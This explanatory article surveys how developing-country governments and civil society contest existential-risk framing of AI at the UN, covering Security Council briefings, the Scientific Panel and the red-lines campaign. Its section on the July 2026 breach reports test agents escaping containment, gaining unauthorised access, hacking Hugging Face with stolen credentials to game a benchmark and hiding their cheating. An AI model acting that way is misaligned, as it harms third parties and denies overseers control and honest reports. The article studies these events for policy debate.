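# Objections from the Global South and civil society to existential-risk framing of AI at the United Nations

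## Existential risk and the UN bodies that discuss AI

Since 2023, scientists, heads of artificial intelligence (AI) companies and UN officials have told UN bodies that AI could end human civilisation or permanently cripple it. Some developing-country governments, digital-rights organisations and scholars object to this framing. They argue that it reflects the priorities of rich countries and the AI industry, and draws attention away from the surveillance, discrimination and exclusion that people already suffer. Others reply that the two sets of dangers share causes and remedies.

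Two statements to the UN Security Council illustrate the distance between the positions. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that if managed poorly "AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole", as The Indian Express reported in *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Three years earlier Ecuador's representative had called the robotization of conflict "an existential challenge that this Council ignores at its peril", according to the United Nations' summary, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*. He treated this more immediate danger as the emergency without denying that AI might one day threaten the species, and much of the dispute takes the same form.

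### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A collapse from which civilisation never recovered would count, even if some people survived. The standard AI example is a superintelligence (a system far more capable than any human) that has no reason to protect us.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large-scale harm, whether or not it threatens extinction. For example, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023) that an AI system that helps people understand biology may also help them create biological weapons. An engineered pathogen that killed fifty million people would be a catastrophe, but it would not cause human extinction.

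Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. The term does not specify how much damage results. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel), a group of 40 experts, uses nearly the same definition in a brief that the United Nations announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief concerns an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was evaluating AI agents, which are programs that plan and act with little supervision. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the agents broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. People then stopped them. This was a real loss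 of control, but a local and temporary one. The Scientific Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that such systems will stay controllable.

Present harms are injuries AI already causes or worsens, such as discrimination, unlawful surveillance, exploited labour and exclusion from services. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) gives the example of deepfake sexual violence, which has become more common online and harms women and children most. Present harms can also be serious. The same report links chatbots that flatter their users and reinforce their beliefs to several severe mental health incidents, some of them fatal.

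These categories partly overlap. Criminals already use AI to assist in cyberattacks, which is a present harm, but the Panel also counts cybersecurity among the fields where a novice with an advanced system might contribute to a catastrophe. Speakers at the UN also use the word "existential" loosely. In September 2026 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, named "three existential threats", which the Center on International Cooperation lists as runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities. Inequality fits the strict definition only if it would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. When a minister calls AI existential, readers need the rest of the speech to tell whether the minister means extinction.

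Framing an issue means choosing which aspect of it to treat as the main one. That choice leads to others about who caused the problem, whose expertise is relevant, and what would count as a solution. Suppose a government buys face-recognition cameras from abroad. The police may present the purchase as crime prevention, a lawyer for people the cameras misidentify may present it as discrimination, and an economist may see it as dependence on a foreign supplier, though all three could have their facts right.

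Extinction-risk framing means presenting AI mainly as a possible threat to humanity's survival. A speaker who mentions extinction once in a speech about something else is not using this framing, and a person can object to the framing and still believe in the risk. A frequent objection is the diversion claim, that attention to extinction risk reduces attention, money or rules for present harms. This claim needs its own evidence about political cause and effect, because the probability of extinction does not settle it.

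### Which bodies can do what

At the UN, framing also affects which body takes an issue up, and the bodies differ greatly in membership and power.

The Security Council is responsible for maintaining international peace and security. Five of its 15 members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) hold permanent seats and can each veto a decision. The General Assembly elects the other ten, which have no veto, for two-year terms. In July 2023 these included the developing countries Brazil, Ecuador, Gabon, Ghana, Mozambique and the United Arab Emirates. The Council can impose obligations on every UN member, such as enforcing sanctions, but on AI it has mostly heard briefings and held debates. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, listed only three Council documents on the subject as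 of August 2025: two meeting records and a presidential statement about science and technology in general.

Security Council members disagree about whether AI belongs on the Council's agenda. Security Council Report found that some want the Council to follow the technology so as to anticipate threats, while others are wary of treating AI narrowly as a security question and prefer the General Assembly and specialised forums. The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings the technology could slip* quoted a European diplomat who defended the Council's role before its meeting of September 2026, saying that the risk of AI escaping control in ways that affect states' security raised issues that "fall squarely within the Security Council's mandate". Presenting AI as a security threat therefore gives a state an argument for handing it to 15 governments, five of them with vetoes, whereas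 treating it as a matter of development or rights favours a body with wider membership, such as the General Assembly.

In the General Assembly, all 193 member states have one vote each, and developing countries form the majority. Its resolutions are mostly recommendations, but it can create new bodies and set their terms, as it did with the Scientific Panel.

The UN human rights office, led by the High Commissioner for Human Rights, monitors and reports on abuses and advises governments, but it cannot impose penalties. Guterres told the Security Council in 2023 that the High Commissioner was alarmed by evidence that AI can amplify bias, reinforce discrimination and enable new levels of authoritarian surveillance. These are the concerns that digital-rights organisations raise most often, so the office is a natural ally for them, though it has much less power than the Security Council.

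Most developing countries negotiate at the UN through the G77 and China. Seventy-seven countries founded the G77 in 1964, and it now has more than 130 members and speaks jointly with China. It works in the Assembly and the economic bodies, where one delegate reads a statement that all its members can accept. The group has no seat on the Security Council. Its partnership with China complicates the division between countries that build AI and countries that only receive it. According to estimates in the Panel's preliminary report, China has 15% of the computing power among the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and the United States has 75%.

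Non-governmental organisations have no vote in any of these UN bodies. Under Article 71 of the UN Charter they can obtain consultative status with the Economic and Social Council, which lets them attend many meetings, submit written statements and sometimes speak. Access to the Security Council is harder because an organisation needs an invitation, either to a formal meeting under rule 39 of the Council's provisional rules of procedure, which covers outside briefers, or to an informal Arria-formula meeting. For its first AI meeting, in 2023, the Council used rule 39 to invite one company co-founder and one scientist from a state academy. In September 2026 it heard three company heads and a scientist. Such guest lists are among the things civil-society critics complain about, but they don't show who asked for an invitation and was not given one.

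Views on existential risk vary within both the Global South and civil society. The Global South, meaning the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific, is a political grouping whose members' interests differ. At that first meeting, Mozambique supported a treaty on AI if credible evidence of an existential risk emerged, while the United Arab Emirates warned against overregulation that would hinder innovation in emerging countries. Civil society includes both digital-rights groups and non-profit groups that campaign about extinction. A person's nationality or employer doesn't reliably indicate their opinion either. Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines and co-chair of the Scientific Panel, spoke of risks "to our species" when the United Nations (2026) released the Panel's first report. Clément Delangue, head of the company Hugging Face, told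 the Council that the unequal distribution of AI, including between strong states and the rest, was a greater danger than powerful AI itself, as reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»* ("AI giants warn of 'existential dangers'").

### How extinction entered the discussion, 2023–2026

The United Kingdom convened the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI on 18 July 2023. Guterres spoke first. After discussing surveillance, disinformation, cyberattacks and weapons, he said that the creators of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) had themselves warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". He added that failing to act on this warning would be a dereliction of duty to present and future generations. He recommended an approach that would address existing challenges and build the capacity to respond to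 future ones.

Clark, the company representative, did not mention extinction or existential risk. He discussed misuse, the unpredictability of AI systems and, at some length, the political leverage that a small number of firms would gain.

Yi Zeng, of the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the Council that both near-term and long-term AI "carry a risk of causing human extinction". In the near term, he said, people have found no way to protect themselves from AI that exploits human weaknesses, and such a system would not even know what humans, life and death are. This argument does not depend on superintelligence, and he had just said that current systems have no real understanding and are not truly intelligent. He had also warned that automating diplomacy could amplify deception and distrust between countries. In the long term, he said, nobody has given a superintelligence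 any practical reason to protect humankind, and finding a solution may take decades.

*AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023), his own version of the speech, is worded a little more strongly and adds that AI may replace humankind. Both versions give a scientist's judgement and outline his reasons, but neither contains a probability or a detailed scenario, so the briefing is weak evidence that extinction is likely. It is stronger evidence against the view that extinction talk at the UN comes only from the global North or from companies, because the extinction warning at this meeting came from a researcher at a Chinese state institution. He began with the UN's development goals and complained that too little AI work went to biodiversity, climate and peace. He also asked for a Council working group on near-term and long-term challenges, and for a central UN role that would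 leave no one behind. The passage on extinction takes up only a few sentences of a long address, so the briefing is hardly a pure case of extinction-risk framing.

Guterres's High-level Advisory Body on AI began its work in October 2023, with 39 members drawn from companies, governments and universities. It published an interim report that year and its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. The list of risks near the start of the final report's summary includes bias, surveillance, disinformation, energy use and autonomous weapons, but not extinction. A few paragraphs later, the report does say that no one understands AI's inner workings well enough to fully control its outputs or predict its evolution. It is more emphatic about exclusion, noting that seven countries belonged to all of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN, while 118, mostly in the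 Global South, belonged to none.

The advisory body proposed a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. It modelled the panel on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports assess climate science for governments. The idea was already in the draft of the Global Digital Compact, according to The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024). Member states decided to create both bodies when they adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024, as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. The Assembly settled the terms in resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025. The Panel's members serve in a personal capacity for three years, with balanced geographical representation. UN News (2026) describes their job as scientific rather than regulatory.

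In September 2025, the Security Council and the General Assembly discussed different risks from AI. At the Security Council's open debate on 24 September, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio listed loss of human control among the risks relevant to the Council's work, according to the United Nations' summary of the *10005th Meeting (PM)*. Delegations raised so many other matters, from autonomous weapons to cyberattacks, that the Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* advised the Council to narrow its focus if it wished to continue discussing AI. The next day, the General Assembly launched the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of states and other participants. According to Klare's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (2025), delegates there left military uses aside and discussed AI's social, economic and scientific implications, and the dangers they named were misinformation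 and threats to human rights.

The Panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and the Dialogue held its first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. By the UN's count, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI during the Assembly's high-level week that September, up from five delegations four years earlier. On 23 September France convened the first Security Council meeting specifically about safety risks from frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and the possible loss of human control over them. France argued that the Council should be involved because AI makes expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields, which is a more modest claim than that AI could cause human extinction.

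The United States also objected, for reasons largely unrelated to discrimination or exclusion. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

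## The case for raising extinction risk at the United Nations

Kratsios was rejecting a proposal that several guest speakers had put to the Council that day, that governments should agree on common rules for the most capable AI systems before one of them does irreversible damage. Set out as premises and a conclusion, the case runs as follows:

1. AI capabilities are rising fast and may soon exceed those of people at most intellectual work.
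2. Developers cannot yet guarantee that they will keep control of the systems they build.
3. If control failed badly enough, or if someone used such a system to build a weapon of mass destruction, the harm would cross borders and might be impossible to undo.
4. No state can contain that harm alone.
5. People can only prevent a harm of this kind, because they cannot repair it afterwards.

Therefore states should act together, through a body that covers all of them, before it happens.

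The fifth premise separates this case from ordinary safety regulation. Flying became safe largely because investigators studied crashes and regulators changed the rules. That method depends on a society surviving each accident and learning from it, which would be impossible after an extinction. Supporters therefore want governments to discuss extinction even though it may never happen, just as governments plan for a nuclear war they hope to avoid.

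A capable AI system with the wrong goal would be enough for the argument if nobody could stop it, even if the system wasn't conscious and didn't hate people. Extinction appears only in the third premise, as the worst of several outcomes, so a person can accept the rest of the argument and still find extinction far-fetched.

### Bengio's two briefings

Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award (the highest prize in computer science) and now co-chair of the Scientific Panel, has put this case to the Council twice. In September 2025 he said that AI had improved faster than experts, himself included, had expected. If this continued, some systems could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks in "as little as five years, maybe 10 years". He said nobody knows how fast AI will advance, but that companies had begun using it in AI research, which might speed up progress.

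Bengio then told the Council that scientists don't know how to design AI that will never harm people and will always follow instructions, according to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an automatic transcript of the meeting. He named three risks. Power could become concentrated in a few companies, countries or individuals. AI could help malicious users with biological and chemical weapons or cyberattacks. And systems could be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals at odds with what their developers or society intend. He gave chatbots that had endangered people in mental health crises as an existing case of misalignment. He described the extreme case as AI operating "irreversibly outside of anyone's control, putting humanity as a whole at risk", and asked governments to plan for such possibilities "even if their probability is small".

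Bengio attributed both a present harm and a possible threat to human survival to the same ignorance about how to align AI. This explains why he doesn't regard talk of extinction as a change of subject. It gives less support to the idea that the present harm leads to the larger threat. A chatbot that flatters a distressed user is not trying to escape supervision, and a company might fix the flattery without learning anything about how to restrain a far more capable system.

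His requests that year were mostly for research and oversight. He wanted much more research on trustworthy AI and on technology that would let countries verify one another's compliance with an agreement, as inspectors do for nuclear materials. He argued that states that don't trust each other will not rely on promises they cannot check. He also asked that the benefits of AI be shared globally.

In September 2026, Bengio told the ambassadors in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that AI agents from leading companies had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide their cheating. He again listed the risks of catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control, and asked for much stricter rules. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system is safe before training it and again before deploying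 it, and they would have to report all security incidents. Governments would license frontier AI, as they do medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and require developers to carry liability insurance.

Such a licence would reverse the usual burden of proof by requiring the company to show that its product is safe, rather than requiring a regulator to show that it is dangerous. Insurance would work through price, with insurers charging careless developers more. That should help with cyberattacks and other harms where victims can file claims, but it would do less about extinction, since nobody would be left to file a claim or pay one.

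Bengio also acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are "a marketing stunt", but replied that many independent experts had validated the agents' behaviour. He also criticised the industry, rejecting its claim that it is trapped in a race and accusing a handful of companies and countries of "taking reckless risks with humanity's fate".

Neither speech contains the word "extinction" or a figure for its probability. In 2026 Bengio called the dangers "real and imminent", then conceded that the future "remains uncertain and debated". The behaviour he described had already happened, so "real" is fair, but the incidents alone do not establish that a catastrophe is imminent.

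### What the company heads asked for

Amodei's evidence for rising capabilities came from his own company. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he told the Council AI could barely write a line of code four years earlier and now writes most of the code at Anthropic. He said that if progress continued for another year or two, "maybe less", it would lead to what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre, meaning a large population of AI systems that outperform human experts. Code is unusually easy to test, since a program either runs or fails, so progress in coding does not by itself show that AI will progress similarly in every other field.

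He named two main risks, the misuse of models (for example, by terrorists seeking a biological weapon) and models becoming too advanced for their developers to control. He argued that both are too serious to leave to economic and technology ministries. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* quoted him as calling the management of AI "the most important global security issue facing the world today".

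His requests were modest by comparison, beginning with narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already prohibits developing those weapons by any method, so a new ban would matter mainly if it placed duties on AI developers, such as checking whether a model gives dangerous help. According to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026), he also wanted common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, and evaluation systems that keep pace with development. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) adds international reporting of serious safety incidents to his list.

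Common testing standards would help because, if every company designs its own test for dangerous biological knowledge, governments cannot compare the results and a company can choose a test its model will pass. Reporting an accident can warn other developers. Both measures require companies to disclose information they might prefer to keep private. Amodei accepted that managing the risks is bigger than any one company. He pledged that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each release safe, but the Council cannot enforce that pledge.

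Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described the danger more mildly. He said some statements by people who build AI were so dystopian that they sounded like bad science fiction. He worried that AI could outpace the bodies meant to govern it, leave a few people with too much power, or make decisions that the public cannot understand or control. Still, Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he accepted that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align and monitor them and keep them safe. He asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, fast and accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts to share warnings.

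Altman supported premise 4 with history. The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* quoted him saying that countries that compete with and dislike each other have still come together "in the face of a powerful new technology". In the news agencies' reports of their speeches, neither he nor Amodei asked for the licences or compulsory insurance that Bengio wanted.

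### Red lines and the Secretary-General

The Global Call for AI Red Lines urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to back them with robust enforcement. Red lines are uses or behaviours of AI that no government or company may permit under any circumstances. Maria Ressa presented the call during the General Assembly's high-level week in September 2025.

Bengio told the Council two days later that he had joined 200 experts, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, in supporting the call. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio; two former presidents, Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia and Mary Robinson of Ireland; and some employees of leading AI companies. The demand therefore has support outside the industry and outside the global North. The signatories do not necessarily agree about extinction, because the call also warns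 of engineered pandemics, mass unemployment, disinformation and systematic human rights violations, and someone worried only about surveillance could sign it.

The breadth probably helped to attract signatures, but states would still have to negotiate the hard questions of which acts to prohibit and who would inspect a company suspected of a violation. With about three months left in 2026, Amodei was still asking the Council to start with a single narrow ban.

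Guterres moved closer to the campaigners over the same period. In September 2025 he gave the Council four priorities: human control over the use of force, coherent regulation, reliable information in conflicts, and a smaller gap in AI capacity between countries. His warning then that "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm" was about weapons. A year later he listed runaway AI with the climate crisis and inequality as "three existential threats", as the Center on International Cooperation noted. He also called for an international body to set AI standards, according to Digital Trends' *UN panel warns that current AI safety measures cannot keep up*.

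His list includes inequality alongside runaway AI, which answers, at least in words, the complaint that concern about runaway AI pushes poverty off the agenda. He did not say which of the three should take priority when they compete for money or diplomatic time. His endorsement gives the argument political weight but adds no evidence for its premises.

### The Hugging Face breach

Supporters now base much of their argument about control on the July 2026 breach. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an internal test of its models' performance on cybersecurity tasks. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed model that was unreleased at the time. OpenAI ran many agents separately and meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet.

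The agents got around both restrictions by using an internal software tool to communicate across separate test runs and by obtaining internet and administrator access that nobody had authorised. They then used stolen or compromised credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Panel's figures, reported by Digital Trends. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated separately and found that about 700 of them joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's forensic timeline contains about 17,600 actions over five days.

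Hindustan Times and METR differ slightly on why the agents broke into another company. Hindustan Times wrote that they were looking for answers to the test. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answer key. In both accounts, the agents were trying to do well on the test.

The Scientific Panel published its analysis on 21 September, two days before the Council met. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the Panel's central distinction between incompetence and misalignment. Developers can often reduce failures of incompetence, such as misunderstanding a question, by making the system more capable. But greater capability can make misalignment worse, because a system that plans better is also better at pursuing the wrong goal. The Panel classed the breach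 as misalignment. The agents had "collectively pursued a goal that developers had not assigned", namely cheating, and had gone to extreme lengths to conceal it.

When it announced its brief, the Panel also accepted a more ordinary explanation for the incident. Its "default interpretation" was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, and the brief lists failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. The Panel was more concerned that today's training methods can produce agents that have their own goals, knowingly break safety rules and hide what they do. The United Nations reported the Panel as saying that stopping this incident was no assurance of control, because future agents may understand the safeguards and plan around them.

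Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the Panel's emphasis presented a company's misbehaviour as a technical mystery. They think the Panel treated the breach mainly as a failure of model alignment when it was a failure of corporate oversight. They also ask why the Panel chose this incident, of all AI incidents, for its first brief. They are right to raise the question of responsibility, since OpenAI chose the test, the models and the containment. But the two explanations are compatible. Even if OpenAI is to blame for a gap in the containment, the public still has reason to ask what the models do when they find one.

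The breach is good evidence for the second premise. A leading developer intended to confine its agents, but several layers of confinement failed at once, and hundreds of agents cooperated on something nobody had asked them to do. The breach was also one of several such incidents. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's agents were involved in an earlier incident in May and that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models reached outsiders' systems during tests. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed a further intrusion, into a government health database.

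These cases do not show how often agents behave this way, because that would require knowing how many similar tests passed without trouble. The setting was also unusual, since OpenAI was testing hacking skill and, as Hindustan Times noted, the lack of guardrails was deliberate. An agent that books a customer's flights works under different conditions.

People also regained control. Clément Delangue told the Council that his company had defended itself with AI, and The Indian Express reported that the company used a Chinese model because comparable American ones had more restrictions. Unlike Bengio, Delangue learned from the public reaction how "anthropomorphic framing and sci-fi imagery" can stoke fear, and he rejected "fear-based narratives" as a guide to decisions. His company sells access to open AI models and has a commercial interest in that view, but it was also the victim of the attack.

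The breach shows very little about extinction. To get from a stolen credential to human extinction, agents would have to keep pursuing a goal after people tried to stop them, secure enough computers and money to survive a shutdown, and obtain some means of killing people everywhere. Human defences would then have to fail in every country. The agents in July did none of this, and their goal was tied to a test. The Panel distinguished what the incident shows from what more capable agents might do later.

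### The premises that remain contested

Few people at the UN now deny that AI is improving quickly, and after July it is hard to claim that developers fully control their systems. The fourth premise is less secure, because even if no state can contain the danger alone, all 193 may not need to act together. The Panel estimates that the United States and China have nine-tenths of the computing power among the leading AI supercomputers, so an agreement between the two might cover most frontier development. They made a narrow deal on AI incidents outside the UN in the same week as the Council's meeting. The case for a universal body is stronger if capable systems become cheap enough to run anywhere, or if one thinks, as Bengio does, that decisions affecting everyone should be made by everyone. The second reason concerns legitimacy and holds even if two powers could manage the risk by themselves.

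The case for UN action also depends heavily on timing. Amodei spoke of one or two years and Bengio, in 2025, of five to ten, though they were describing slightly different achievements and both were extending a trend that could slow down or speed up. The Global Dialogue took almost two years to get from agreement in principle to its first full session. If Amodei is right, a treaty negotiated at that pace would arrive after the systems it was meant to govern, so short timelines make the demand for UN action more urgent but also make the UN less likely to meet it. If he is wrong by a few decades, governments have time to gather evidence before they choose rules.

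The probability of extinction is even harder to estimate, because there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. Bengio argues that the stakes justify planning even if the chance is small, but the strength of this argument depends on how small. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-thousand chance that AI kills everyone gives an expected loss (the probability multiplied by the number of deaths) of eight million lives, which would make it one of the most important problems in the world. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected loss is eight lives, and almost any other use of diplomats' time would be better.

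The value of a UN agreement depends on how much it lowers the risk of extinction, so agreeing on the probability of extinction would not settle what the UN should do. An agreement that cut the chance from 1 in 1,000 to 0.9 in 1,000 would save 800,000 lives in expectation. If the main developers ignored the agreement, it would save nobody, however high the original risk. Governments would also have to weigh the expected benefit against any harm the rules caused, including delays to the medical advances that Amodei also described to the Council.

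## What developing-country governments object to

The government of a country with no frontier AI company has little to license or inspect. It buys AI from abroad, deals with the accidents and follows standards that others wrote. When ministers from Africa, Asia and Latin America speak about AI at the UN, they mostly talk about this position. They object that others make the rules without them, that inequality and dependence are the main danger, that weapons already in use matter more than future machines, and that the Security Council is the wrong place to deal with AI. Few governments make all four objections, and they disagree about whether the Council should deal with AI.

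### What they say about extinction

Few, if any, developing-country ministers appear to have told the UN Security Council that AI could never threaten humanity's survival. Six developing countries held seats when the Council first discussed AI in July 2023, and none of them dismissed that risk, according to the meeting's verbatim record.

Mozambique came closest to accepting the existential-risk framing. Its deputy foreign minister said that caution was warranted about AI becoming impossible to control safely, and that some models already had capabilities beyond their creators' understanding and control. His list of what his government wanted began with a treaty, which Mozambique would support if credible evidence of an existential risk emerged. The list also included privacy laws and a pact for sharing technology with countries at an early stage of AI development.

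Requiring "credible evidence" puts the burden of proof on the people who warn of extinction, whereas Bengio would put it on the companies. Because a treaty could not be negotiated after an extinction, Mozambique would have to accept evidence of something less severe, such as a system that resisted being shut down. The minister did not say what evidence would be enough.

According to the United Nations' press summary, Ecuador's representative said that the Council ignores the existential challenge of robotised conflict "at its peril". The verbatim record has the milder phrase "cannot neglect". Both versions are English translations of his Spanish speech, and both keep the word "existential". He also took the wider danger of AI seriously, raising alignment and asking how people can ensure that AI's discoveries "will serve us rather than destroy us". He compared this to a question that Einstein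 and Oppenheimer had once asked themselves, and called it the challenge that lies ahead today.

Brazil took no side. Its representative read out a paragraph written by ChatGPT, said it contained conceptual imprecisions, and argued that any discussion had to start from humility because even the best researchers could not yet assess the full scale of the challenges. Ghana's representative spoke of risks that could be "detrimental to our common humanity" but did not mention extinction. Gabon and the United Arab Emirates did not mention it either.

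The plainest denials of existential risk came from the American government and an American company. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told the Council in December 2024 that there was no evidence that current forms of AI presented any existential risk. According to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, the United States' representative listed "so-called 'existential risks'" the following September among the "ideological fixations" that endanger progress. He put social equity on the same list, so a government that thinks talk of extinction draws attention away from inequality would agree with him only in part.

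Six developing countries (Algeria, Guyana, Pakistan, Panama, Sierra Leone and Somalia) also held elected seats at that 2025 meeting, and the UN's summary records no such denial from any of them. This is weaker evidence than the verbatim record of 2023, because a press summary reduces a whole speech to a sentence or two. It still suggests that most of these governments are arguing about who decides and what comes first, and that they don't disagree with Bengio mainly over the probability of extinction.

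### Rules made elsewhere

Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, spoke at the same Council meeting as Altman and Amodei in September 2026. She said that developing countries could not be reduced to "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*. She also said they should not merely receive standards they had too little part in shaping.

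Her point about standards applies to the request from both company heads for common standards for testing AI models, because whoever writes a test decides what counts as failing it. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford University, had told the Council a year earlier that leading models underperformed in many languages other than English and reflected narrow cultural assumptions, according to the United Nations' transcript. If testers worked only in English, a model might pass a safety test even though its safeguards failed in Lingala, which millions of Congolese speak. Leaving countries out of standard-setting is unfair, and it can also make the standards worse.

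At the same meeting, the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, gave an example of how this can happen. He said that Britain would put AI at the heart of its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, and that it was working towards "a single set of global principles and standards", according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Most African countries take part in the G20 only through the African Union. Miliband also spoke of seizing AI's potential for "the Global South and Global North alike", which concerns sharing the benefits, while Wagner had asked for a share in the decisions.

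Other leaders made the same complaint in speeches to the General Assembly that week. The Los Angeles Times' *A (permanent) seat at the table of power* (2026) reported that Botswana's president, Duma Boko, wanted African countries included in discussions about AI, critical minerals and rare earths. According to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused a handful of technology companies of promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" while bypassing the UN and its Scientific Panel. He said that failing to regulate them would be an unforgivable omission. Lula and Bengio would probably agree about the race, though they start from different concerns.

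Khalilur Rahman, the foreign minister of Bangladesh, chaired the Assembly's debate and said at its close that 128 delegations, two-thirds of the speakers, had raised AI. The Straits Times quoted him saying that many had framed it as a question of governance: "Who designs it, who benefits?" They had also asked who bears the risks and who is accountable when harm occurs. He was summarizing the whole debate as its chair, so his remarks aren't evidence of Bangladesh's own policy. The count includes every speech that mentioned AI, so it doesn't show how many delegations were worried about extinction or inequality.

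A government can want a say in the rules for AI whatever it believes about the risk of extinction. One that believed AI might kill its whole population would have more reason to want a say, since its citizens would die whether or not their country had built the system. Agreement among 193 governments is slow, but Ghana's representative argued in 2023 that without global consensus it would be difficult to limit the spread of AI. His argument is strongest for systems that anyone can download and run.

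### Inequality and dependence

In September 2025, Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, told the Council that internet coverage was 38% in Africa and above 68% worldwide. He added that Africa had 18% of the world's population but only 1% of its capacity for storing and processing data, according to the United Nations.

The 1% figure measures where the machines are, which is not quite the same as who can use them, because a company in Algiers can rent computing power in Frankfurt. Renting eases the shortage, but it makes the company more dependent on a foreign owner, who sets the price and can end the contract, and on a foreign government, whose laws apply to the building.

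Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, warned the same meeting of a "risk of digital colonialism, particularly in Africa". The phrase generally refers to foreign companies owning a country's digital infrastructure and profiting from its data, while the country has little control over either. Attaf said Africa was working to avoid being left behind but refused to become "a lab rat" for testing such technologies.

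Developing-country governments fear getting too little AI and getting the wrong kind, and one country can suffer both. It might have no data centre of its own but still have foreign face-recognition cameras that nobody has tested on its population. Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, raised both fears at the UN in September 2026. He said AI could widen access to knowledge and improve public services if governments managed it well, but if they managed it badly, it could widen the gap between rich and poor, put people out of work, leave vital systems exposed and make developing countries rely on foreign technology and rules.

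Gabon's representative made a more concrete point about dependence in 2023, when she discussed AI tools for peacekeeping, such as those that detect armed groups or monitor ceasefires. She argued that unless local people learned to use and maintain these tools, the benefits would disappear when the international forces left, and the crises might return.

How much developing countries would lose by being excluded from AI depends on how much it would help them, and estimates differ widely. The World Bank said in August 2026 that AI could give developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade if they acted quickly on power, connectivity and skills. A month earlier, the International Monetary Fund estimated that AI could, under the right circumstances, make sub-Saharan Africa's economy about 4% larger over the next decade, The Straits Times reported. That is about 0.4% a year,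 which would help a poor country but is far less than a century of development. If the IMF's estimate is closer to the truth, developing countries would lose less by waiting for safe systems than some of their ministers suppose.

Developing-country governments also disagree about how much regulation would help. At the 2025 meeting, Panama's foreign minister called urgently for an international regulatory framework that would ensure transparency and equal access. In 2023, the United Arab Emirates had said that emerging countries needed flexible rules because their growth depended on research and development. The Emirates is a rich country with ambitions to build AI, so strict rules on developers could harm it more than Panama. But it also wanted states to agree on common rules "before it is too late".

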